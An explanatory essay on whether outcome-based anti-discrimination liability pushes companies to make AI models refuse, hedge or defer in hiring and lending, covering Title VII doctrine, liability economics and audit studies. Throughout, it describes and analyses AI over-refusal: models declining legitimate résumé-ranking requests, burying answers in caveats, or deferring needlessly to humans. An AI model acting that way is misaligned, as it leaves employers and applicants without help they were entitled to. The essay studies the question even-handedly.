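# Does liability for discriminatory outcomes make AI models refuse and hedge in hiring and lending?

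## What outcome-based liability is, and how a model can hold back

Employers and lenders use AI models to help them judge job applicants and borrowers. In the United States, some anti-discrimination laws make a company liable when such a tool produces unequal results for men and women, or for people of different races, even if there is no proof that the company intended them. This is called outcome-based liability. In response, the companies that build and use the models might make them hold back from judging people at all.

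An employer with 300 applicants for a supervisor's job might give the résumés to a model and ask for a ranking. The model may return a ranked list. It may return a list but describe the first forty candidates as "broadly comparable" and add a page of warnings about bias. Or it may return a short paragraph saying that a human should decide. Whether legal risk explains the second and third responses depends first on what the employer is liable for.

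### Treatment, impact and the three steps of proof

The main federal statute on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its oldest prohibition forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. An employer who told the model to favor men would be engaging in it. An applicant who sued would have to prove the motive, directly or by inference.

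The second theory, disparate impact, goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass on intelligence tests for certain jobs at its generating plant. The company had not designed either requirement to measure the ability to learn a particular job, and both shut out black workers at a higher rate than white ones. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court still ruled unanimously for the workers, holding that good intent does not redeem procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and have nothing to do with measuring job capability.

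A model can have the same effect as the diploma requirement. If it favors unbroken employment, and more women than men in the pool have taken time out to raise children, women will rank lower even though nobody mentioned sex. Intent is hard to locate in such a case. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, considers whose intent might count (the people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who chose and tested it, or the users) and observes that a system's outcomes, by contrast, are easy to see. Disparate impact is therefore the natural theory for a complaint about a model.

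The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Supreme Court in 1989 left workers with the burden of persuasion throughout, even on whether the employer had a good business reason. Congress overrode that in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote the test into Title VII in its present form, which has three steps.

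1. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. Pointing to a lopsided workforce will not do.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that another practice would meet the same need with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

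The U.S. Code has an exception to the first step that lets an applicant challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A language model's ranking seems to fit that description well, since nobody can isolate and test the part that marked down a career gap. This is an interpretation of the text, though, and courts may disagree.

The statute doesn't define either of the key phrases in the second step. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, puts the question more plainly in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) as whether the screen actually measures what the job requires. For the 300 applicants, convincing evidence would show that the people the model ranks higher go on to do the job better. The model's own explanation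 of its ranking, however fluent, would be much weaker evidence.

With software, the alternative in the third step is often a corrected version of the same program. The Harvard chapter gives Amazon as an example. In 2015 the company discovered that a résumé-screening algorithm it had built, but not used, was penalizing female applicants. If Amazon had used the tool, it might have pleaded business necessity, but once someone at the company knew of the bias, adjusting the algorithm would have been an obvious alternative.

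Title VII covers only employment, but the same chapter notes that other statutes give similar protection in housing and credit. Under the previous administration, the Justice Department and other federal agencies said in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing law covers automated systems just as it covers any other practice. Unlike most employers, lenders must also give accurate and specific reasons when they turn down a borrower, even if the model behind the decision is opaque.

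### The four-fifths rule

Suppose that 200 of the 300 applicants are men and 100 are women, and that the employer interviews the 136 people at the top of the model's list. They turn out to be 100 men and 36 women. The selection rate, meaning the share of a group's applicants who get through, is 100/200 or 50% for men and 36/100 or 36% for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives

0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72.

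Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), federal enforcement agencies generally treat a group's rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The ranking's ratio of 0.72 is below that threshold. If just three women had taken the places of three men, the rates would have been 39% and 48.5%, and the ratio would have been 0.804, slightly above the threshold.

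The rule is a screen, not the legal test, and Title VII contains no percentage. A low ratio gives an enforcer a reason to look more closely, but the employer may still win on causation, business necessity or the lack of a better alternative. The ratio also does not account for sample size. Among 300 applicants, selection rates of 50% for men and 36% for women differ by about 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty. Among 75 applicants with the same rates (25 of 50 men, 9 of 25 women), the ratio is still 0.72, but chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

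An employer who sees 0.72 cannot add points to the women's scores, because Title VII forbids adjusting the results of employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. Throwing the results away can be unlawful too. New Haven did that with a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates outperformed the others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city had violated Title VII because it lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. The employer can still gather proof that the ranking predicts performance, or find a better practice before the next round of hiring. It can also stop asking models to rank people, which is the option that raises the worry about refusal.

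The rule's future is in doubt. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its regulations. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, with no effect on how other agencies use the Guidelines. None of this repeals the statute or changes state law, which now diverges from the federal position. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate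 Impact Liability* (2026) that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII.

### How strict the liability is

Disparate impact liability is only partly strict liability, and it is closer to negligence than that term implies. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under intent-based liability, it pays only if it acted with a forbidden purpose. Disparate impact resembles strict liability in that an applicant need not prove intent. But an employer whose ranking shows a ratio of 0.72, and who can prove that the ranking serves the needs of the job, has broken no law unless it refuses a less discriminatory alternative.

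The Harvard chapter uses the term only for a different kind of rule, an outright ban on using AI for some purpose. If a state banned employers from using AI in firing decisions, a dismissed worker would only have to show that the employer had used it. The employer could not defend itself by giving a business reason.

If a rule accepts no amount of care as a defense, doing less of the activity is one of the few ways a company can cut its risk. If a rule allows justified practices, the company can also protect itself by doing the work well and keeping the evidence. How strongly disparate-impact law pushes toward refusal therefore depends on how expensive and how reliable the business-necessity defense is, and informed people disagree about that. Some scholars cited in the Harvard chapter fear that employers will win too easily, because a model tuned to the employer's goals can pass for a business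 necessity almost automatically. They add that as AI spreads, it may become harder to argue that a system without AI would work as well. If they are right, disparate-impact law gives companies little reason to restrain their models.

The Office of Legal Counsel sees much heavier pressure. In its view, nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group, so the threat of suit pushes employers to make decisions by race. This predicts that employers will adjust their results, not that they will stop judging applicants. The Office's remedy would also remove most of the pressure. It reads business necessity as requiring only that a practice rationally serve a valid business purpose. Wherever courts accepted that reading, a company would have an easy defense and less reason to make a model refuse.

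Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions. In the example, the employer is the deployer, the organization that uses the tool on people. The developer, which built the model, is usually a different company, and the statute does not mention developers. According to the Harvard chapter, at least one federal court has held that the vendor of an AI system can be liable for a hiring decision as the employer's agent. Still, the party with the clearest legal risk is generally not the one that trains the model. Anyone who thinks that Title VII shapes the training of general-purpose models has to explain how the employer's risk affects the developer.

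### Refusal, hedging and deferral

A model can hold back by refusing, hedging or deferring. It refuses when it declines the task, as when an employer asks for a ranking and gets none. It hedges when it answers with so many caveats, or so little commitment, that the user gets less help than the model could have given. The list with forty "broadly comparable" candidates is a hedge if the model could have told them apart. It defers when it passes the decision to a human. Deferral can accompany a refusal, as when the model produces no ranking and recommends using a recruiter. It can also leave the model's work intact, as when the product shows the full ranking but requires a recruiter to sign off before anyone rejects an applicant. An employer might lose a good deal of time with the first kind of deferral and a few minutes with the second.

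Each of these can enter at four places.

Training is the deepest source of a model's tendency to hold back. If a developer rewards a model for declining to compare people, the model will tend to decline for every customer, whatever the customer's legal position. The system prompt, the standing text that a developer or deployer places ahead of the user's request, is easier to change. A single line in it, such as "do not recommend whom to hire", can make a model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered.

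A filter is separate software that checks what goes into or comes out of a model, and it may block an answer or alter it. A company under legal pressure can add a filter that corrects a system and leaves it running, as Meta did with its housing advertisements. Federal prosecutors sued Meta in 2022 because its algorithms disproportionately delivered ads for majority-Black areas to Black users and ads for majority-white areas to white users. The company agreed to add a second algorithm that rebalanced the results of the first.

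The last place is the contract or usage policy. A developer's terms may forbid customers from using a model for hiring decisions, or may require human review, even though the model would rank all 300 people on request. An experiment on the model would find no refusal, but employers who obey the terms would go without the ranking.

These causes are easy to confuse from the outside, because a model may write "a human should make this decision" as a result of its training or of a vendor's system prompt. One check is to send the same résumés to the model without the vendor's instructions and filters. If the refusal disappears, training alone did not produce it.

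A model is sometimes right to hold back. If an employer asks which of the women are likely to become pregnant, or wants applicants ranked by photograph, a careful human assistant would refuse. If the employer supplies no job description, it is good practice to ask for one before ranking anybody. If nobody has checked whether the model's rankings predict performance, a warning that says so is accurate, and the employer may need it to stay within the law. Over-refusal is refusing a legitimate request that the model could have met safely. For example, a model over-refuses if it turns down an employer who supplies a clear job description, asks for a ranking on skills the job needs and plans to review the results. A count of refusals alone doesn't show how many were over-refusals, because it depends on what people asked for and how well the model could have done the task.

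### The claim as a chain

The claim that liability makes models less useful joins four things in order:

liability → company decision → model behavior → loss to users.

A company sees that it could be liable for unequal outcomes, so it changes a model, prompt, filter or contract. The change makes the model refuse, hedge or defer more, which leaves employers, lenders, applicants or borrowers worse off than a fuller answer would have.

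Each link needs its own evidence. The best evidence for the first link would be a company's own record of why it made a change, or a difference in product behavior that follows a difference in law, for instance between places with and without disparate-impact liability. A refusal alone doesn't reveal the motive behind it. The company might have feared bad publicity or a suit for intentional discrimination, or it might have been obeying a direct command. Some of the seventy-five AI bills in the Harvard survey, introduced between 2022 and 2024, require a human to take part in AI-assisted decisions. Where such a bill becomes law, the statute itself requires deferral, whether or not anyone fears unequal results.

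The second link is the easiest to test by experiment. Researchers can keep the résumés and the request the same, change the system prompt or the model version, and count how often the model refuses or hedges. These experiments can show how a change affects the model's behavior, but not why a company would make it.

Evidence for the third link must show what people do after the model holds back. The employer with 300 résumés still has to fill the post. It may read them all carefully, skim the first fifty, or use another tool, and the applicants may fare better or worse than they would have under the model's ranking. The loss from holding back is the difference between that outcome and the one a full answer would have produced.

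## The case that liability makes models refuse, hedge and defer

A company that lets its model rank job applicants may have to pay if the rankings are unlawfully discriminatory. If the rankings are good, the company collects a small fee, but most of the benefit goes to other people. The employer fills the post sooner, and a capable applicant with an odd career history gets an interview. Because the company bears the whole cost of its model's bad answers and receives only part of the value of the good ones, it will withhold some answers that are worth giving.

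### When it pays to answer

Let v be what the company gains from one decision, p the chance that the decision leads to liability, and L the cost of that liability. A company that cares only about expected profit will answer only if

v > pL.

This condition leaves out the benefit to everyone else. Suppose that v is $5, p is 1/1,000 and L is $10,000, and that the answer is worth another $20 to the employer and the applicants. Expected liability is $10, so the company would lose $5 on average by answering. It therefore declines, even though answering would have produced an average net gain to society of $5 + $20 − $10 = $15.

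The same $10 appears in both sums because the example assumes that L equals the harm to the people the model wrongly marks down. It also assumes that the company cannot charge anyone for the $20.

Now suppose that a $1 test halves p, which cuts expected liability to $5. Under strict liability, the company would still lose $1 by answering (5 − 1 − 5 = −1), so it declines, although its answer would now be worth $19 to society. Under negligence, if courts count the test as due care, a company that runs it owes nothing when an answer does harm, so it answers and gains $4.

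| Choice | Company, strict liability | Company, negligence | Society | Society without the $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Answer without testing | −$5 | −$5 | +$15 | −$5 |
| Test, then answer | −$1 | +$4 | +$19 | −$1 |

The first row assumes that refusing costs the company nothing. If refusing carries $2 of expected liability, a company under strict liability would lose $2 by refusing but only $1 by testing and answering, so it answers.

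A company can also hedge. Suppose a vague answer, such as the list of forty "broadly comparable" candidates, still earns the company $3 because the customer keeps paying for the service. It also gives a plaintiff little evidence, so p falls to 1/10,000 and expected liability to $1. The company gains $2, more than it would from refusing or giving a full answer under strict liability. If the vague list is worth $4 to everyone else, society gains $6 instead of $19. Under negligence, the tested full answer earns the company $4, so it has no reason to hedge.

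Deferral also lowers the vendor's risk because, if a recruiter makes the final decision, the vendor can argue that the recruiter, not the software, rejected the applicant. Sometimes deferral takes a company outside a law's scope. Dean Ball (2025), in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, notes that advocates criticized New York City's 2021 law on AI in hiring because even a cursory human review of the software's recommendations let a business avoid complying. This gives businesses a reason to add a human reviewer, whether or not the reviewer improves the decisions.

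### How much activity strict liability allows

The economics behind this argument comes largely from Steven Shavell, who distinguished a potential injurer's level of care from their level of activity in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Drivers, for example, choose both how carefully to drive and how many miles to drive. For an AI company, running the test is care, and the number of people its model judges is activity.

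Shavell wrote social welfare as

W = a(x, y) − y·l(x),

where x is care, y is activity, a is the injurer's own benefit after paying for care, and l is the expected harm from each unit of activity. Under strict liability the injurer pays for all the harm, so its private payoff is also a(x, y) − y·l(x). Since the two expressions are identical, the choice that is best for the injurer is best for society. Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care pays for none of the harm. Only a(x, y) is left in its payoff, and it keeps adding activity until one more unit brings it no benefit at all. Shavell's example is a careful driver who goes out on a whim, because the remaining risk to pedestrians costs the driver nothing.

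The last column of the table is a small example of this result. Without the $20 of benefit to others, a tested answer costs society $1, so the company is right to refuse, as it does under strict liability. Under negligence, it would answer and gain $4 while other people bore $5 of expected harm.

This result holds when the victims are strangers to the injurer and can do little to protect themselves. Rejected applicants fit that description fairly well, at least in relation to the software vendor. Borrowers are the lender's customers, and Shavell showed that the choice between the two rules matters less when customers know the risks they face. But few borrowers can know how a lender's model treats people like them, and when customers misjudge the risk, strict liability is again the only simple rule that gives the right result.

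Shavell doubted that courts could use negligence law to control how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it. For driving, courts would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, which takes far more information than deciding whether someone drove carefully. For a hiring or lending model, they would have to decide whether the company's model judged too many people or too few.

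On its own, this theory favors strict liability and implies that some refusal is beneficial. Shavell (2018) went further in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, objecting to the courts' practice of reserving strict liability for unusual activities. An argument that liability causes too much refusal needs premises beyond this theory.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

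The missing piece is the $20. In Shavell's basic formula the only benefit of the activity is the injurer's own. If each unit of activity also brings other people a benefit b, welfare becomes

W = a(x, y) + y·b − y·l(x),

but the company's payoff under strict liability stays the same. The company now pays for the harm it does to others and receives nothing for the good, so it does too little. For a single answer with a test that costs c, strict liability suppresses a worthwhile answer whenever

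v < c + pL < v + b.

With v at $5, c at $1 and pL at $5, this happens as soon as the unpaid benefit, b, exceeds $1, so a benefit far smaller than $20 is enough for the argument.

A negligence rule reduces the problem but does not remove it. A company that gains only 50 cents from an answer will not spend $1 on a test, even though the tested answer would be worth $14.50 to society.

Economists usually call such benefits positive externalities. A 2006 article by Jeong-Yoo Kim, cited in *The economics of activity levels in tort liability and regulation*, compares strict liability with negligence for activities that produce them. Tort theorists have more often worried about the opposite error. According to *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, the standard view is that people who only have to behave reasonably take the right precautions but do too much of the activity.

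How much of the $20 goes unpaid depends on who receives it. Shavell also analyzed businesses that sell a product and injure strangers. Under strict liability, taxi drivers raise their fares by the expected cost of accidents, and passengers who value the ride enough still take it. A vendor of hiring software could likewise raise its price by $2 if $15 of the $20 goes to the employer. The vendor could then run the test and answer at a profit, and the employer would still be $13 better off. Only the $5 that goes to applicants, who are not the vendor's customers, would go unpaid.

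Some products do not have a separate price for each use. A developer that charges a flat monthly fee for a chatbot earns no more when it ranks résumés than when it suggests a recipe, so the developer has little reason to accept the added legal risk of ranking résumés. The argument is therefore stronger for general-purpose chatbots than for specialized hiring or lending software, whose customers pay for this service.

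Shavell's 1980 model also leaves out some reasons to refuse, because it assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run and that companies do not mind risk. A company can win a lawsuit and still have to pay its lawyers, and one that fears a single ruinous judgment will be more cautious than expected costs alone would make it. Fixed penalties can also encourage refusal. A state might charge $20,000 for a violation that did $10,000 of harm. The company with $5 to gain would then answer only if p were below 1/4,000, compared with 1/2,000 if the penalty equaled the harm.

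### One answer has no rate

So far p has been a probability for a single decision, but courts and agencies judge disparate impact on rates over many decisions. Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* objects to the disparate impact standard for resting on statistical patterns.

One rejected woman is not a disparity. Among the 300 applicants for the supervisor's job, recommending one more woman would have lowered the employer's risk slightly, and recommending one more man would have raised it. Neither recommendation has a p of its own that anyone could put into the formula. (A claim of disparate treatment can arise from a single answer, so the simple version works better there.)

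The condition makes more sense when applied to a whole product. Suppose a vendor gains $5 from each of the 100,000 decisions its model makes in a year, or $500,000 in total, and faces a 10% chance of a $10 million judgment over that year's results. The expected cost is $1 million, which is still an average of $10 per decision, but the vendor is now choosing whether to offer the ranking feature at all.

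A model that handles one résumé at a time lacks the data to predict whether its answer will widen or narrow a gap across thousands of applicants, so it can't refuse only the risky cases. A company worried about disparate impact would more plausibly switch off ranking for everyone. It could also leave ranking on and adjust the results until selection rates looked acceptable, in which case users would see no refusals.

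Legal risk also depends on scale. Shavell assumed that doubling an activity doubles its expected harm. Legal risk under disparate impact need not grow in proportion, because the same gap between groups is harder to attribute to chance in a larger pool of applicants. A small employer may face almost no risk from a ranking that would be a serious legal risk for the vendor's largest customer.

### Who holds the view

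Many statements of the view concern Colorado's 2024 AI law. The state repealed and replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect, according to the law firm Goodwin in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the original with reservations, complaining that it was "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". Critics of this and similar laws more commonly claim that liability will discourage companies from building or using AI. A separate claim is that liability will change what a model tells its users.

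Ball makes the first claim. He was writing about a dozen or so similar state bills, and he worried mainly about the cost of compliance. He borrowed an estimate made for the European Union's AI Act, which put the extra cost at up to 17% of a company's AI spending and more typically at 5–15%. He also expected many lawsuits and slower adoption of AI. In one of his examples, a business owner who filters résumés with ChatGPT cannot tell whether the law applies, but Ball does not predict that ChatGPT will refuse to filter them.

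Industry groups and politicians mostly made similar arguments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that Colorado's law could harm useful existing tools and "stifle positive future innovation". Reason Foundation pointed to legal risks and costs for every business that uses AI in its daily work. Lisa Frizell, the Colorado Senate minority leader, told CBS News in *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* (2026) that the law would have "a chilling effect on attracting tech businesses" and had already driven some away.

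An employer who gives up a tool for these reasons loses its rankings, but the model is unchanged and would still rank applicants for anyone who asked. Paperwork costs also differ from pL because a company covered by the law pays for a risk-management plan however many questions its model answers. Paperwork could lead to refusals, or to a ban in the terms of use, if a developer kept its model out of hiring and lending to avoid those costs, but Ball's essay does not make that argument.

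Far fewer people make the second claim explicitly. The clearest account of hedging is *Don’t Teach the Robots to Lie* (2025), by Greg Lukianoff and Adam Goldstein of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organization. They predict that developers will train models to answer as if the personnel department and the lawyers were watching, "softening and obfuscating outputs to avoid anything potentially hurtful or actionable", and they apply this to résumé filters, advice chatbots and mortgage underwriting. They also say companies might withdraw services outright. Some websites have blocked visitors from states with strict age-verification laws, and Lukianoff and Goldstein point out that losing access to insurance or banking products in the same way would matter much more.

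FIRE had similarly predicted that an early version of a Texas bill would lead developers to "handicap their models" to avoid any recommendation that someone might call discriminatory, even if that made the models less useful. In *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Inserra (2026) says that Colorado's law would inevitably end with "developers restricting lawful speech from their AIs".

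The most explicit statement of this case comes from xAI, in the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that opened its lawsuit against Colorado over its model Grok. According to xAI, complying with the state's law would mean that candid analyses and recommendations likely to produce disfavored results "will have to be altered, diluted, or withheld entirely". The last two correspond to hedging and refusal. xAI says a developer might make these changes by, for example, retraining the model or hard-coding extra guardrails on its responses.

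Other critics expected the law to distort models' outputs. The Trump administration warned in its December 2025 executive order, quoted in KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025), that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results". NetChoice, an industry group, said the law would make developers conform their models' outputs to the state's idea of fairness. These statements do not support a claim about refusal, because a model that gives a false ranking has not refused to give one.

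Even the explicit statements are weak evidence that outcome-based liability causes refusal. They are predictions, and xAI made its prediction in a lawsuit it was more likely to win if the court believed that prediction. Lukianoff and Goldstein criticize the Texas law as well as Colorado's, although the Texas law as passed requires intent. Inserra also expects the Texas law to restrict what models say. Their argument is at least partly about vague rules and government enforcement, which can exist under any standard of liability.

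Colorado's 2024 law required developers to use reasonable care, according to xAI's own complaint, so it did not impose strict liability either. It belongs in the negligence column of the table, where the company tests its model and answers. Critics can reply that nobody knew what reasonable care would require. Ball reports that a Colorado task force spent months on the law without agreeing how to define the duty. That uncertainty weakens the incentive to answer, but in the worked example it would have to be severe to make refusing the better choice. If q is the chance that a court accepts the $1 test as due care, the company's expected gain from testing and answering is 5 − 1 − 5(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is above one in five.

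xAI's terms of service, which the complaint also describes, fit the incentive argument better than its predictions do. The consumer terms forbid people to use Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about credit or employment, and list such decisions among examples of failing to comply with the law. The terms for business customers contain no such express ban, and xAI told the court that human-resources staff can use Grok to screen résumés. The complaint does not explain the difference. A company following v > pL might well draw the line in the same place, because a business customer who pays for help with decisions is worth more to it than a consumer on a flat fee.

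## The rival cases that liability improves models or skews their answers

Under a negligence rule, the company in the worked example runs the $1 test and then answers. Supporters of disparate-impact liability expect real companies to act similarly. They think the risk of a lawsuit leads companies to examine and repair their tools, then keep using them to judge applicants. Some opponents of the law also expect companies to keep using the tools, but to tilt the results toward some groups. If either side is right, counting refusals would miss the law's main effect.

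### Liability as a reason to test

*When Machines Discriminate*, Bains's report for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, concludes that laws against intentional discrimination are not enough, because intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision. A developer that never looks for a disparity has no intent for a plaintiff to prove. Under disparate-impact law, not having looked is no defense, so the developer has a reason to find the disparity before a plaintiff does.

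Bains described the mechanism more fully in 2024, in Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination*. A company that expects to justify its model in court will want to show that the model serves a valid purpose and that no less discriminatory design was available. It can show this most easily if it compared designs while building the model. Bains therefore expects developers to collect more representative data, audit their models for unequal results, and refine their post-training, the stage when a developer shapes how a trained model behaves.

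Burrows cites a case that did not involve AI, in which the EEOC won relief in 2021 for women whom a trucking company had turned down because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test had anything to do with driving a truck, and many of the women had already done the job successfully. Burrows also credits the law with getting employers to drop arbitrary height and weight limits and unnecessary degree requirements.

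These are advocates' arguments, and the predictions about AI are no better tested than xAI's. The mechanism can also produce refusals, because developers would use post-training both to reduce a model's bias and to teach it to decline. Bains's own first example of a biased algorithm is Amazon's résumé screener, which the company scrapped instead of repairing. The difficulty of repairing a tool partly determines whether a company fixes it or gives it up.

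### How to search for a less discriminatory model

Suppose that 150 of the 300 applicants, half of the men and half of the women, would do the supervisor's job well. Model A is the one that picked 100 men and 36 women, for a ratio of 0.72. Of those 136 people, 113 would do the job well. Model B also picks 136 people, 113 of whom would do well, but it picks 92 men and 44 women. Its selection rates are 46% for men and 44% for women, so its ratio is 0.96. Both models are right about 240 of the 300 applicants, or 80%, but they make mistakes about different people.

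Researchers call this model multiplicity. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), if a model is less accurate than the data allow, other models exist that are about as accurate but make different predictions. Unless the company happened to choose the one with the smallest disparity, it can "almost certainly" find a less discriminatory one with some effort. A basic search has five steps.

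1. The company sets a minimum standard of performance, such as 80% accuracy on past applicants whose records it kept out of training.
2. It trains many models, varying the random starting point, the sample of data or the features that the model uses.
3. It discards every model that falls below the standard.
4. It measures the gap in selection rates between groups for each remaining model.
5. It uses the model with the smallest gap.

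A company can also compare different types of model before refining one, an approach that *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) applies to mortgage lending.

Skeptics object that such a search never ends, because the next model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. Let u be the smallest gap found so far and Q the gap of the next model. The expected improvement from training one more model is

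g(u) = P(Q < u) × E[u − Q | Q < u],

or the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average size of the improvement if it does. If training a model costs k and the company values removing the whole gap, from 1 to 0, at w, it should stop once g(u) ≤ k/w.

The company does not know either part of g(u), but it can put a ceiling on both. The improvement can't exceed u, since a gap can't shrink below zero. For the chance of improvement after t models, Hays and colleagues prove a ceiling of

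1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)),

where δ is the risk that the ceiling fails at any point in the search. With δ at 5%, the ceiling after 60 models is about 11%. If the best gap so far is 5 percentage points, one more model would reduce it by at most 0.57 points on average. After 500 models, the figure is 0.09 points. The company could show a court this calculation as evidence that it had searched enough.

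In practice the gains may run out sooner. Hays and colleagues tried the method on public datasets about credit, employment and mortgages, using three standard types of prediction model. After about 60 models, each new one added only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten.

This suggests that repairing a model can take little computing, but only if training it does too. An employer that rents a general-purpose language model cannot retrain it 60 times. It could compare prompts or rival vendors' models in a similar way, though these experiments did not test that. The gap that remains after one search may still be large, and better data or a different design might reduce it further. The best test result among 60 models is also probably due in small part to chance, so that model's gap will tend to be larger among real applicants.

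The law doesn't settle how much money or performance a company must give up to adopt an alternative. Hays and colleagues point to the federal housing department, which stressed in 2020 that companies need not bear "materially greater costs" to adopt one. In 2023, the department said that some added cost would not rule an alternative out.

### What lenders do under the threat of liability

U.S. lenders have used algorithms under anti-discrimination law for decades, so their conduct is some of the best evidence on whether liability leads to testing. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Everyone they interviewed at an institution covered by the fair-lending laws described a compliance unit, and almost all believed they had to test their models. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't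 even do this review".

Many lenders that found a disparity searched for a fairer model, usually by removing one input at a time and retraining. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the best. Others accepted no loss of performance. One interviewee complained that modelers would treat a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful. Another pointed out that the same companies let their models degrade by several percent before retraining them. Executives could overrule the compliance staff and accept the legal risk. Some institutions searched mainly to have a record that would satisfy the regulator.

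The interviewees were motivated less by lawsuits than by worry about examinations, in which federal supervisors routinely inspected a lender whether or not anyone had complained. Employers face nothing comparable under Title VII, because the EEOC depends almost entirely on complaints. One lawyer said that testing without a legal mandate could increase a company's risk, presumably because a plaintiff could use the results. Liability without inspections may therefore lead to much less testing in hiring than Black and colleagues found in lending. They also interviewed no one from a smaller lender, and people who work in compliance have reasons to describe it favorably.

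### A tool can pass an audit and still discriminate

A company's tests can also miss the problem. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a vendor that screened job applicants by having them play short online games. To build a model, pymetrics compared the gameplay of at least 50 of a client's current employees with that of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who played more like the employees. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022.

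The vendor accepted the four-fifths rule as its standard and tried to remove bias from every model. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the rule's minimum of 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio for each position separately, because employers hire for one job at a time. For Black applicants, 10.6% of positions fell below 0.8 by a margin that chance was unlikely to explain. For Asian applicants, 5.3% did. About 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people went to positions that showed such a disparity against the applicant's own group. If the models had recommended these applications at the same rate as those of the most favored group, they would have recommended about 40,800 more.

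*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) illustrates the difference with Bana's example of a model that favors a group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs. Such a model might recommend 80% of Black and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30% of Black and 60% of white applicants for finance jobs. If each group's applicants were split equally between the two kinds of job, both groups would have an overall rate of 55%, although the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate in finance would be only 0.5.

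Stanford University (2026) reported that the researchers did not yet know why the tools were biased. They also could not tell how well the models predicted job performance, or whether a less discriminatory model was available for any position, so the study does not establish that an employer broke the law. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. A model that scores games may also behave differently from a language model that reads résumés.

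The study still weakens the case that liability leads companies to fix their tools. A vendor that tests against a legal standard may stop once its chosen measure looks acceptable. Official guidance can encourage this. Bommasani and colleagues note that New York City's sample calculation for its required audits appears to combine data from different positions and employers. A better audit rule might correct the problem, but the researchers worry that their findings will make vendors less willing to share the data such audits need.

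This case shows little sign of refusal, since pymetrics recommended an average of 58% of applicants for each position. However, vendors that left the market because of legal risk would not appear in the data.

### Liability as pressure to decide by group

The Office of Legal Counsel, in its opinion of June 9, 2026, argues that the EEOC's guidelines make employers decide by race because the lawful alternative costs too much. An employer whose test produces a disparity can defend the test with a study showing that it predicts job performance. Under the guidelines, the written record of such a study must cover 34 "essential" items, and the employer may then have to defend the study in court. It can avoid both by making sure no disparity appears. The Office cites the Supreme Court's 1989 warning that racial quotas could become the "only practicable option" for many employers.

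The Office would keep disparate impact only to expose likely intentional discrimination. It would make business necessity easier to prove and require applicants to show that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would work as well at no greater cost. It bases this partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting rights. Burrows replies that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race to draw an electoral district, which has little in common with race-neutral rules for employers.

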